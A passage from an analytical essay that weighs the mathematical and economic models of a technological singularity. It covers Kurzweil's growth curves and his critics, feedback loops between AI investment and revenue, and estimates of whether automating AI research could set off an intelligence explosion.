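| 60 | 403 | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ | 4 months |

The growth is enormous, but knowledge remains finite however far the table continues. Kurzweil accepts this, writing that growth rates will stay finite in the strict mathematical sense and that the curve will only *look* vertical to people who have not enhanced their own minds.

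Sandberg asks why spending should grow at its own fixed rate, when better technology makes the economy richer and leaves more to spend. If funding in the example were proportional to knowledge, the equation would become dW/dt = 0.1W², and knowledge would reach infinity after ten years. Knowledge would still reach infinity in a finite time if funding rose more slowly with knowledge. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003), like Aghion, Jones and Jones, finds that any power of W above 1 is enough.

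But that date may be very distant. If funding rose only with the hundredth root of knowledge, knowledge in the example would take 1,000 years to become infinite and would reach only about 490 after 60 years. Kurzweil's formula, which never reaches infinity, gives 3.8 × 10¹⁶ after the same 60 years. So whether a model contains an infinity is a poor guide to how fast things will change in a human lifetime.

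Kurzweil considered the stronger feedback and rejected it, partly because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. He also draws an analogy with the internet, which does not become twice as valuable to him when it doubles in size. He thinks its value to each user rises with the logarithm of the number of users, and a logarithmic feedback on knowledge produces only double exponential growth. But this argument concerns the usefulness of networks, not the productivity of research. Its conclusion also depends on the exact form of the feedback, since Sandberg points out that squaring the logarithm would again make knowledge infinite at a finite date.

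### What the model implies about money

Kurzweil did not fit this model to spending data. His curve for the twentieth century is a separate formula that he fitted to the prices of the machines. But his own facts allow a rough test of the model, in which the growth rate of computing power is directly proportional to spending. Between the 1940s and 2005, the doubling time fell from three years to one, so the growth rate tripled. If the model were right, spending would have roughly tripled too, but it grew far more than that, as a handful of projects became a trillion-dollar industry.

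The increase in spending depends on what counts as spending on computation. If it was ten-thousandfold, each tenfold increase would have raised the growth rate by only about a third, even if money caused all of the acceleration. The feedback Kurzweil describes may well exist, but if so it has been far weaker than his equation assumes. His model leaves out anything that would make each improvement harder to find than the last.

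### Where the year 2045 comes from

Since the curve never reaches infinity, Kurzweil had to choose a level of computing power that would count as the singularity. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs his reasoning. Kurzweil estimates that all living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second. He expects that in the early 2030s $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world will spend about a trillion dollars a year on computation, so each year's new machines would match that total. He does not call this the singularity, because he thinks the expansion of intelligence would not yet be profound enough. He dates the singularity to the mid-2040s, when he expects each year's new machines to have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

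AI Impacts asks why the events of the early 2030s would not already be a profound disruption, and finds no clear answer. The factor of a billion might serve as an upper bound, by which point something drastic should surely have happened, but the calculation gives no particular reason to choose that factor.

The choice of threshold changes the date that Kurzweil's fitted formula gives. With spending at a trillion dollars a year, new machines would match all human brains in 2026 and exceed them a thousandfold in 2034, a billionfold in 2049 and a trillionfold in 2055. (The appendix also gives 2049 for the price level that the main text expects in the mid-2040s.) Kurzweil can fairly reply that a trillionfold disagreement about the threshold moves the date by only 29 years. But that holds only while the curve keeps steepening, and it concerns only hardware. Kurzweil agrees that software is even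 more critical, and expects it to come from the study of the brain.

### The price of computation since 2005

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil reports that a dollar, adjusted for inflation, bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as when the earlier book came out. By his formula, the increase should have been about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023. The doubling time should have shrunk from 14 months to 11 over those years, but his figure implies an average of about 16 months. Growth was still exponential, but the extra acceleration he had attributed to growing resources did not appear, even though the industry was spending far more than before.

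The 16-month figure may overstate the pace of improvement. Kurzweil compares an ordinary desktop processor from 2005 with a Google chip built specially for AI, so the figure includes the gain from switching to specialized hardware. In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI studied a single type of chip, the graphics processor, on which most AI runs. They examined 470 models released between 2006 and 2021 and found that performance per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that AI chips were improving by around 30% a year, which is about the same pace.

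### Modis and the S-shaped curve

Theodore Modis, a physicist, forecaster and persistent critic of Kurzweil, argues in *There Will Be No Singularity* (2011) that all exponential growth in real processes is the early part of an S-shaped, or logistic, curve. Such a curve follows the equation dX/dt = r(K − X)X, where X is the quantity that grows, K is its ceiling and r is a constant. While X is small, K − X hardly changes, so growth looks exponential. As X approaches the ceiling, growth slows toward zero.

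Kurzweil wrote that technology was reaching the "knee of the curve", where an exponential trend becomes noticeable and soon afterwards explosive. Modis replies that on an S-curve this stage can come no later than about 13% of the way to the ceiling. By that point the quantity is 13% below the exponential it had followed, and it can grow less than eightfold before reaching the ceiling. In a 2012 book chapter, *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, he estimates that about tenfold growth remains.

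Kurzweil had already answered the general point. He agrees that each technology follows an S-curve, but says that a new one takes over as the old one levels off, so that successive S-curves add up to continuing exponential growth. Matter and energy are finite, so there must be a final ceiling, but he does not expect technology to come near it this century.

The price record supports Kurzweil. If computing had been at Modis's knee in 2005, its price-performance should have leveled off after improving about tenfold. By Kurzweil's count it improved 11,200-fold, and even a doubling every two and a half years would give nearly 150-fold by 2023. Modis could say that the knee comes later, but his rule can't be used to predict how much growth is left without an independent way to find the ceiling.

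Modis's argument is stronger when he uses broader measures of change. He noted that the growth of US output was no longer exponential. He also calculated that if historical milestones followed an exponential trend, there would be more of them in 2025 than in the entire twentieth century, which he thought implausible in 2012. In a 2021 article, he found no milestones from the previous twenty years comparable to DNA, the transistor or nuclear energy, although the trend implied there should have been five.

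The forecast for 2025 was plainly wrong, but it did not come from Kurzweil's own rule. If the rate of progress doubles every ten years, 2025 should have contained roughly six years of progress at the pace of 2000. Kurzweil assigns 20 such years to the whole twentieth century. A list of milestones that ends in 2021 also leaves out most of what AI has done since.

### Hofstadter and the missing knee

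The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected in 2006 that an exponential curve has no knee. The apparent bend depends on the scale of the chart. If a quantity doubles every year, a ten-year chart seems to turn upward near the end. On a twenty-year chart, those same ten years look flat, and the turn appears near the end of the second ten. Hofstadter added that a trend in technology is not a law of nature like those of physics.

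Kurzweil's best answer is in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, his reply to another critic. When the early internet grew from 10,000 connected computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later it grew from 10 million to 80 million, and although the curve had the same shape, the effects changed the world. This is a reasonable defense of the idea that smooth growth can have a turning point for society. But nobody can find that point from the curve alone, without also knowing how much computing power it takes to change people's lives.

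### Myers, Kelly and the chart of milestones

Kurzweil's most famous chart, "Countdown to Singularity", plots events from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. Its horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and its vertical axis shows the time from that event to the next. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line. The gaps shrink from two billion years, between the first life and complex cells, to 14 years, between the personal computer and the web.

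In 2009 the biologist PZ Myers complained that many of the early events were arbitrary choices. Kurzweil had already addressed this objection in the 2005 book by plotting fifteen lists of key events, including ones from *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The points scatter more widely but follow the same line.

This makes it unlikely that Kurzweil produced the pattern by picking events himself. But the compilers could all share a bias, and two of the fifteen lists are by Modis, who had drawn on many of the others. People know more about recent events and find them more important. Many of the chart's biological entries also follow our own ancestry, from mammals to primates to *Homo sapiens*, and a history of another lineage, such as beetles, would include different events. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber has suggested that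 the way people remember recent and distant events could create an illusion of acceleration. It is also unclear what kind of curve the data follow. Modis fitted a huge S-curve to his collection of milestones, with the present near the middle, while Kurzweil replotted the same data and saw continuing acceleration.

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, made a different objection in 2006 on his blog, The Technium. Because the chart measures time backward from the present, its line runs down toward "now" in whatever year someone draws it. A chart drawn in 1500 would have shown the singularity arriving in 1500.

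The geometry supports much of this. If an event happened 1,000 years ago, the next one on the list must have followed in less than 1,000 years, so recent events can only have short gaps. But the axes do not force the points onto a sloping line, because evenly spaced events, say one every 100 million years, would form a horizontal row. The slope therefore shows that the listed events get closer together toward the present, although compilers in any century would produce the same pattern if they remembered the recent past better.

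In his reply, Kurzweil called the blogger Kevin Drum's extension of the chart beyond its last point "utterly invalid" and agreed with Kelly's reasons why nobody can extend a chart of this type. His forecasts therefore have to rest on the price of computation, which he plots against ordinary calendar years.

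## The view that money, attention and talent feed one another

In his equations, Kurzweil has spending on computers grow at a fixed rate without explaining why it keeps growing. Later writers have tried to explain the growth with a chain of causes in which an impressive demonstration attracts attention, then money and recruits, which lead to better machines and revenue. Most of these writers argue for only two or three of the links.

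### From a demonstration to money and recruits

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost any mental task as well as people. According to LessWrong's *AGI Sputnik Moment*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel imagined in a 2011 interview how a demonstration of AGI could start the cycle, if it was impressive enough to convince the public and private organizations that AGI was feasible. Money would then pour into building AGI through computer science, and this approach would overtake rival methods such as simulating the brain. The name refers to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States in 1957. The entry gives Deep Blue's victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov as a smaller event of the same kind.

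The original Sputnik supports only part of this. The United States founded NASA within a year, and the agency's share of federal spending passed 4% in 1966 but fell to about 1% by 1975. The Moon landings had brought prestige, but no income to pay for further missions. So a demonstration can set off one large rise in funding without starting a loop. LessWrong also raises the possibility that governments would pull back after such a moment, which might reduce funding. Goertzel and his coauthor Joel Pitt instead expected rapid progress, and thought any attempt to regulate it would be futile or dangerous.

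Rivalry can bring in money even without public excitement. In *Intelligence Explosion*, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) listed two motives among the things that could accelerate AI. Employers want cheaper and more reliable workers, and companies and governments want to build powerful AI before anyone else does. The other accelerators were better hardware and algorithms, larger datasets, advances in psychology and neuroscience, and faster science in general. They also listed "speed bumps" that could slow progress, such as the end of Moore's law and running out of easy discoveries. They treated these influences separately and did not link them in a loop.

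Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that ChatGPT had set off a "techno-capital acceleration". In one year, the chipmaker Nvidia's data center sales had risen from an annual rate of about $14 billion to about $90 billion.

The field also attracted recruits. Benjamin Todd, a cofounder of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports in *Will we have AGI by 2030?* that OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and that the number of machine learning papers has doubled roughly every two years. He notes that it is hard to tell how many of these people advance the technology and how many sell it.

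### From spending to better machines, and back to revenue

In *Three Observations*, a February 2025 essay, Sam Altman made the best-known case for continuing to spend on AI. His first observation is that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Going from $1 billion to $10 billion therefore buys the same improvement as going from $10 billion to $100 billion. On its own, this looks like a reason to stop at some point, since each equal improvement costs ten times as much as the last.

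Altman's third observation is that equal steps in intelligence bring "super-exponential" growth in social and economic value. He therefore sees no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future.

The conclusion that investment will keep paying off depends on value growing super-exponentially with intelligence. Suppose each tenfold increase in spending adds one point of intelligence. If each point multiplies value by six, value grows exponentially, but spending grows faster, and eventually the investment no longer pays. If successive points instead multiply value by 5, 10, 20 and 40, value has grown 1,000-fold after three points, as much as spending, and 40,000-fold after four, when spending has grown 10,000-fold.

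Altman offers no data for this observation, although the whole argument depends on it. Value to society also differs from revenue for the company that paid for the training. His second observation, that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, widens this gap. He points out that lower prices lead to much more use, but a company that sold only last year's abilities would need to sell ten times as much to earn the same money, so it has to keep building better models.

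Altman's example of falling prices also seems to be wrong. He says the price per token (a word or piece of a word) fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. *From GPT-4 to AGI*, another chapter of Aschenbrenner's series, reports a four- to sixfold drop in OpenAI's prices between the same two models. Altman's figure fits GPT-4o mini, a smaller and much cheaper model.

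Four months later, in *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman described the loop as already running. He wrote that the economic value of AI had started "a flywheel of compounding infrastructure buildout". He called a separate loop, in which AI tools help researchers build better AI, "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". The first loop could continue for years without AI doing any research, as long as customers kept paying.

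Aschenbrenner tried to check whether AI revenue justified the investment. He estimated that the computers used to train GPT-4 cost about $500 million, compared this with the billions of dollars a year that Microsoft and OpenAI earned from AI, and concluded that every tenfold increase in investment had so far brought the necessary returns. But that revenue wasn't all profit, because the companies also had to pay their staff and run the models. He also described the boom as "investment-led", because companies order chips years before the resulting models earn anything. Until then, the loop depends on investors' confidence, and losing that confidence could stop it even if the technology kept improving on schedule.

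Todd considers revenue the hardest measure of AI to game, because companies will not keep paying for something useless. By his figures, the revenue of the leading AI developers tripled in 2024 and rose 4.7-fold in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026 it grew at a rate of 5.5-fold a year, reaching an annualized total of about $100 billion. If it only tripled each year from then on, it would reach roughly $10 trillion in about 2030, nearly a tenth of the world's current output. Todd thinks systems that earned so much would have to be close to AGI. But he also expects revenue growth to slow if capabilities stop improving, so the extrapolation can't show that such systems will exist.

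### Why the growth cannot be repeated

Aschenbrenner's most original argument is about what happens when the inputs stop growing so fast. He measured progress in tenfold increases in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. He expected about five such increases in the four years after GPT-4 and more than ten over the 2020s. At its fastest, Moore's law amounted to 1 to 1.5 per decade.

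Much of this growth can happen only once. A few years earlier, spending a million dollars on one model had seemed outrageous. By 2030 he expected single computing clusters to cost between $100 billion and $1 trillion, which he considered close to the most that companies or the economy could afford. After that, spending could grow only as fast as the economy, at about 2% a year, and a tenfold increase would take 116 years. Chipmakers were also gaining speed by using less precise numbers and by designing chips specially for AI, a switch they can make only once. Algorithms would keep improving, but more slowly, because most talented scientists and engineers would already be working on AI. If AGI had not arrived by the early 2030s, he expected "a slow slog".

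This was his answer to the suspicion that every generation thinks its own decade is special. He argued that we should spread our uncertainty about AGI over tenfold increases in effective compute rather than calendar years. Suppose AGI needs between one and 15 more of these increases, with every number equally likely. A decade with ten increases would have a two-thirds chance of producing it, while the remaining five might take several decades. If AGI could need as many as 30, the chance falls to one-third. The argument does make this decade unusually important, but the probability depends on an upper limit that nobody knows.

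Aschenbrenner's spending forecasts have, if anything, turned out too low. He expected about $500 billion of AI investment worldwide in 2026. According to Metatrends' *Supersonic Tsunami*, a newsletter, five American technology companies alone committed about $690 billion to capital spending that year, most of it for AI. Revenue, which has to pay for the rest of the cycle, looks weaker than he forecast. He thought one large technology company might reach an annual rate of $100 billion from AI by the middle of 2026, but Todd's October figure for the leading developers together is about that size. The comparison is rough because Google's AI revenue is hard to separate from the rest of its business.

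Aschenbrenner did better on the technology. In 2024 he asked what a model could do if it could think for millions of tokens. OpenAI's models have since written more than 100 billion tokens in solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics, which Todd equates to about a thousand years of human thought. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach's scorecard from May 2026, calls the method of counting tenfold increases "unusually well calibrated". His most important forecast, that models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, is still unresolved. He also had money at stake, since he launched the essays alongside an investment fund for AGI, according to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* in The New Atlantis.

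Todd reached a similar conclusion in March 2025 and updated it in October 2026. He expects computing power and the research workforce to keep growing quickly until at least 2028 and to meet limits around 2030. By then, AI revenue must cover the cost of the next round of training, and AI must contribute to research before companies run out of people to hire. If both happen, progress can continue or speed up; otherwise it slows.

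The two men disagree about which limit AI will reach first. Aschenbrenner thought electricity would be the hardest to supply, and that chip production had plenty of room to grow. Todd is more worried about chips. AI already uses about half of the most advanced capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes all the leading AI chips. Once that use doubles, further growth would depend on new factories, which need machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. In a pessimistic case, ASML's output would let chip production grow by only 20% a year from 2029. With chips improving by 30% a year, computing power for AI would then grow by about 50% a year, after at least tripling each year before that.

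Todd estimates that progress that used to take two years would then take three to five, or five to seven if the research workforce also stopped growing quickly. He says trillions of dollars in revenue might ease these limits, since TSMC has invested only about $150 billion over the last five years and AI companies could afford two or three times as much for electricity.

Rental prices for AI chips already suggest a shortage. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd noted in 2026 that these prices had risen by 30% in four months, after falling by about 30% a year. He took this as a possible sign that AI was becoming more valuable, which would encourage companies to build more data centers. But higher rents also mean each dollar buys less computing power.

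Leaving aside a major pause, Todd gives about a 40% chance to AI having transformative effects within the next few years, 30% to a slower route that gets there before 2036, and 30% to everything else. He says any of these figures could move by 25 percentage points depending on the day. These odds are less stark than "AGI by 2030 or not for a very long time", which is how his argument can easily be read.

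### Land and the claim that capital is in charge

These writers mostly assume that people invest because they expect to gain by it. In the 1990s, the British philosopher Nick Land argued instead that capital drives the process and people are its raw material. His 1993 essay *Machinic Desire* describes the history of capitalism as an artificial intelligence assembling itself out of human resources. *Meltdown*, published a year later, opens with the Earth captured by "a technocapital singularity" that began with Renaissance commerce and navigation, and in which markets learn to manufacture intelligence.

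The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen borrowed Land's phrase "techno-capital machine" for a much more optimistic manifesto in 2023. Herald Business, a Korean newspaper, summarizes his version as a spiral in which investment in technology produces more capital, which goes back into technology. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, find the same idea in effective accelerationism, a Silicon Valley movement for unconstrained technological development. Its supporters want a feedback loop between intelligence and energy use that drives both to infinity. O'Neill and colleagues worry less about the movement's faith in technology than about its faith that markets will steer technology well.

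Land's claim is hard to test because he gives no growth rate or threshold. But it suggests that human rules will not hold capital back for long. Aschenbrenner, who wanted data centers built as fast as possible, complained in 2024 that climate commitments, permits and environmental reviews stood in the way of the power plants they needed. He called these barriers "entirely self-made". If he is right, people still have some control over how fast the data centers are built.

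### When a loop becomes a runaway

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a fourfold rise in spending on AI leads to better models, more revenue and fresh investment, and so to a later rise in spending by a factor of 4 to the power *k*, which causes another in the same way. The number *k* is the product of the strengths of the separate links. If capability grows as spending to the power 0.5, and the money available for the next round grows as capability to the power 1.6, then *k* is 0.8. Each rise in spending is then smaller than the one before, because the weak first link outweighs the strong second one.

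| Round | Rise, k = 0.8 | Total, k = 0.8 | Rise, k = 1 | Total, k = 1 | Rise, k = 1.2 | Total, k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 12 | 4 | 16 | 5.3 | 21 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 29 | 4 | 64 | 7.4 | 155 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 60 | 4 | 256 | 11 | 1,700 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 106 | 4 | 1,024 | 18 | 30,000 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 486 | 4 | 1.0 million | 1,280 | 4.3 × 10¹⁵ |

With *k* = 0.8, each rise is smaller than the last. The exponents 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … add up to 5, so spending levels off at 4⁵, or 1,024, times its starting level. With *k* = 1, every rise is fourfold and growth is exponential. With *k* = 1.2, the rises keep getting larger, which makes this the only runaway of the three, although more spending leads to more spending in every case.

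If every round takes the same time, even *k* = 1.2 gives only double exponential growth, as in Kurzweil's formula. To reach infinity at a finite date, the rounds would also have to keep getting shorter, as in Yudkowsky's example. The time needed to build power plants could limit how short they get, since Aschenbrenner estimates that an efficient gas plant takes about two years to build.

Todd's revenue figures don't establish that *k* is above 1. If each year were one round and spending followed revenue, successive annual growth of 3-fold, 4.7-fold and 5.5-fold would imply a *k* of about 1.4 and then 1.1. But earlier in 2026 Todd found that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the combined growth rate rose as Anthropic became a larger part of the total. For example, if one company starts with revenue of 10 and triples it every year, while another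 starts with 1 and grows tenfold every year, their combined revenue is 11, 40, 190 and 1,270. That total grows 3.6-fold, 4.8-fold and then 6.7-fold, although neither company's growth rate has changed.

Todd has a better argument for increasing returns. Extra computing power lets a company both run more copies of its models and train better ones, so the number of AI workers and the value of each can rise together. How far this offsets rising costs and competition is an empirical question. But neither his argument nor Aschenbrenner's requires *k* to stay above 1 for ever. The loop could fade after a thousandfold increase in spending, as long as it had first produced machines that could take over the research.

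## The view that machines will replace the scarce researchers

Todd and Aschenbrenner expect money, chips and recruits to run short by about 2030, unless AI has by then taken over enough of the research to keep progress going. Another group of writers considers that handover the most important event. In their view, money and talent lead up to it by producing the first machine that can do AI research as well as people can. Once that machine exists, every improvement in AI also adds to the supply of researchers, so progress can speed up even if budgets and staff stop growing.

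Hiring cannot do the same for long. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites an estimate that OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year. The company employed 3,000 people in March 2025. If its staff kept growing at that rate for ten years, it would have 12 million employees, about the population of Belgium.

Software is much easier to multiply than human researchers. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI could run 20 million artificial researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. They divide the roughly 10 trillion tokens that OpenAI's chips can generate in a day by the half a million or so that AI systems have used on research tasks in runs of up to eight hours. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would need no more computing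 power than today's systems and that no chips are left for paying customers. Even if it were 1,000 times too high, OpenAI could still run 20,000 artificial researchers.

### Solomonoff's infinity point

Solomonoff wrote equations for this handover in 1985. His simple version, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* retells, has the same series of ever shorter doublings as Yudkowsky's 1996 example. Solomonoff called the end of the series the "infinity point".

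His fuller model also includes money. C is the effective size of the research community, people and machines together, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. A fixed yearly budget R adds machines at the rate dC/dt = Rx. The community improves computers at a percentage rate proportional to its size, so dx/dt = aCx, where a is a constant. Suppose that people alone would double x every two years, and that the budget at first buys enough machines to enlarge the community by 10% a year. C then becomes infinite after 6.9 years, even though spending never grows. With a tenth of the budget, it still does so after 12.5 years.

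The weak point is the constant a, which makes every doubling as easy as the last, but Moore's law has needed more and more labor and capital. Moravec later found that slower than exponential improvement can be enough for an explosion. If the nth generation of machines thinks n times as fast as the first, the generations take 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on units of time, and the total time grows without limit. If it thinks n² times as fast, they take 1, ¼, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which add up to about 1.64.

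### Chalmers, Yudkowsky and the returns to intelligence

In his 2010 paper, Chalmers broke Good's claim into premises that a critic could attack one at a time. He used "AI" for machines of human-level intelligence, "AI+" for machines more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for machines as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argued that there will be AI before long, AI+ soon after, and AI++ soon after that, unless something such as a disaster or a decision to stop prevents it. By "before long" he meant within centuries and by "soon" within decades, so the conclusion does not require a sudden jump.

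The last step depends on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which holds that gains in intelligence yield proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine that is 10% more intelligent than its designer can build a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, and each successor does the same, the 25th generation is more than ten times as intelligent as the original designer. Chalmers thought the real gains might be larger, because the difference in ability between Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing's designs led to the computer while an average person designs nothing important.

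This is good evidence that a little extra ability can matter a great deal at the start of a field, but not that the same advantage would bring the same gain after 25 rounds of improvement, when the easy ideas have gone. The philosopher David Thorstad has since attacked the thesis partly for that reason. It is also unclear what "10% more intelligent" means, because the choice of scale affects whether progress seems to accelerate, as it does with chess ratings.

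Yudkowsky asked a similar question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). When a mind invests thought in improving its own thinking, how much extra thought does it get back to invest again? He called this the problem of "returns on cognitive reinvestment". His main evidence came from evolution. Our ancestors' brains grew roughly fourfold within a few million years, and he saw no sign that the later gains took much more natural selection than the earlier ones. This suggests that better brains did not get much harder to find. But it doesn't show how much a better brain would help in finding the next improvement, because natural selection did not get better at finding improvements as brains grew.

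### The research growth equation

Recent work uses a model that separates those two quantities. The economist Charles Jones published its basic form in 1995 to explain how ideas drive economic growth. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the research effort that goes into improving it. Then, with suitable units,

dA/dt = A^(1−b) E^m.

The exponent m measures the returns to adding effort. If m is 1, doubling effort doubles progress. If m is 0.5, doubling it brings only 1.4 times as much progress, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent b measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality, E^m / A^b, which rises with effort and falls with past progress.

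While people do the research, research effort (E) grows only as fast as companies can hire. If E stayed constant and b were 1, A's growth rate would halve each time A doubled. To keep that rate steady, E has to grow b/m times as fast as A, which is why the run-up takes so much money and talent.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many researchers on the same chips, so E = kA, where k is a constant. The equation becomes

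dA/dt = cA^(1+m−b), with c = k^m.

This is the equation of Aghion, Jones and Jones with φ = m − b. If m exceeds b, the growth rate rises as software improves, and A reaches infinity after 1/((m − b)g) years, where g is the initial growth rate. If m equals b, growth is exponential. If m is less than b, growth slows. The table shows all three cases for an initial growth rate of 100% a year, compounded continuously.

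| Years | A when m − b = 0.2 | A when m = b | A when m − b = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 13 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 98 | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | 3,125 | 55 | 19 |
| 4.5 | 100,000 | 90 | 25 |
| 5 | no finite value | 148 | 32 |

Machines do all the research in every column, but only the first column shows an explosion. Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow therefore depends on the further assumption that m is larger than b.

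### What the estimates say about m and b

Researchers often combine the two exponents into the ratio r = m/b, the returns to research effort, which must be above 1 for an explosion. Chan and colleagues start from estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published in 2025 for three fields of AI research, with central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging the exponents gives m = 1.40 and b = 1.01, so each doubling of A takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

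In this scenario, each doubling of A takes less time than the last but about 1.5 times as many researcher-hours, because the workforce doubles along with A. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) argues that progress can speed up on the calendar while each improvement needs more work, provided that enough contributors work in parallel and share their results. It counts progress as recursive self-improvement only if each system in a whole sequence helps to produce a successor that can make a comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. Chan and colleagues' scenario meets this criterion if we count chips, but not if we count researcher-hours.

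An m of 1.40 is suspiciously high. It implies that twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as much progress, whereas Jones's model normally caps m at 1 because researchers get in one another's way. With m at 1 and the same ratio r, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17.

The starting pace matters even more. A doubling every 4.5 months is a 6.3-fold improvement a year. Tadepalli settles on 2.5-fold, giving most weight to the cost of running models, whereas Chan and colleagues use the cost of training them. At Tadepalli's pace, the 17 months would become almost three years, even if r stayed the same.

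The true value of r may also be below 1. Of the three estimates behind the average, only the one for language models has a 90% interval entirely above 1. All three come from years when companies were rapidly adding computing power, and some of the gains attributed to research may have come from that added power, which would make the estimates of r too high. Chan and colleagues also note that most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, which would make them too low. The evidence makes an explosion plausible after full automation, but it isn't enough to predict a date.

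### Cheaper copies and better minds

The assumption E = kA implies that enough mediocre researchers can replace one excellent researcher. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* similarly calls the growth in the usual model a "labour explosion", because the machines become more numerous without becoming more intelligent.

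Tadepalli's model therefore divides research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much work a chip can do on the tasks AI has already taken over, and capability is the share of tasks AI can do at all. An explosion requires both to improve quickly enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit the pace of research. Capability gains alone spread a fixed stock of chips over more tasks without enlarging the artificial workforce.

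How much the human tasks matter depends on whether more work on one task can make up for less on another. Suppose that AI can do 90% of the tasks and has unlimited computing power. If no such substitution is possible, moving all the human researchers to the remaining 10% makes research at most ten times as fast. With the degree of substitution in Tadepalli's baseline, the limit is about 370 times as fast. He takes that degree from a model of the whole economy, and nobody has measured it for AI research.

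Since no public list of AI research tasks exists, Tadepalli estimates capability from the time horizon measured by the evaluation group METR. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the mix of short and long tasks in METR's tests, he calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work still left to people. Research never becomes fully automatic in his model, but an explosion can occur if the human share shrinks quickly enough.

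| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns in efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Returns in capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. His firmer conclusion is that efficiency is more likely to be the limit, since it has the lower returns in 80% of the simulations. Even this conclusion assumes that METR's 96 tasks resemble AI research. A system could have an unlimited time horizon, meaning perfect reliability on tasks of that kind, and still have poor judgment about which experiments are worth running.

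Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask how much more productive AI research becomes when models gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests. This approach avoids having to describe how machines and people divide the work. By their calculation, AI progress would accelerate without any growth in outside inputs if each point raised research productivity by at least 15%. Their best estimate from engineers' own reports of how much faster they work is about 9%, which they think is probably too high.

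That 9% is an average over a gain of 16 points between February 2025 and the middle of 2026. It corresponds to a fourfold rise in productivity, whereas meeting the threshold would have required roughly a tenfold rise. But the effect of each point has probably been increasing, so the average could stay below the threshold for some time after the latest models had crossed it.

### Experiments and delays

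Artificial researchers would still need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot cause an explosion. Better algorithms let each experiment use less computing power, but they also make the next model effectively larger, so the same chips can run no more full-scale tests than before.

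If researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, this limit largely disappears. They already predict how large models will perform from much smaller ones, though some methods prove useful only at scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms for the main stage of training have improved 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the leading models but only 1.5-fold a year at small scale. They also describe an extreme case in which capability is T times the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. If T is fixed at 100, better algorithms help until A reaches 100 and then add nothing. Whether small experiments are enough remains an open question, and company data on experiments could do more to settle it than further theory.

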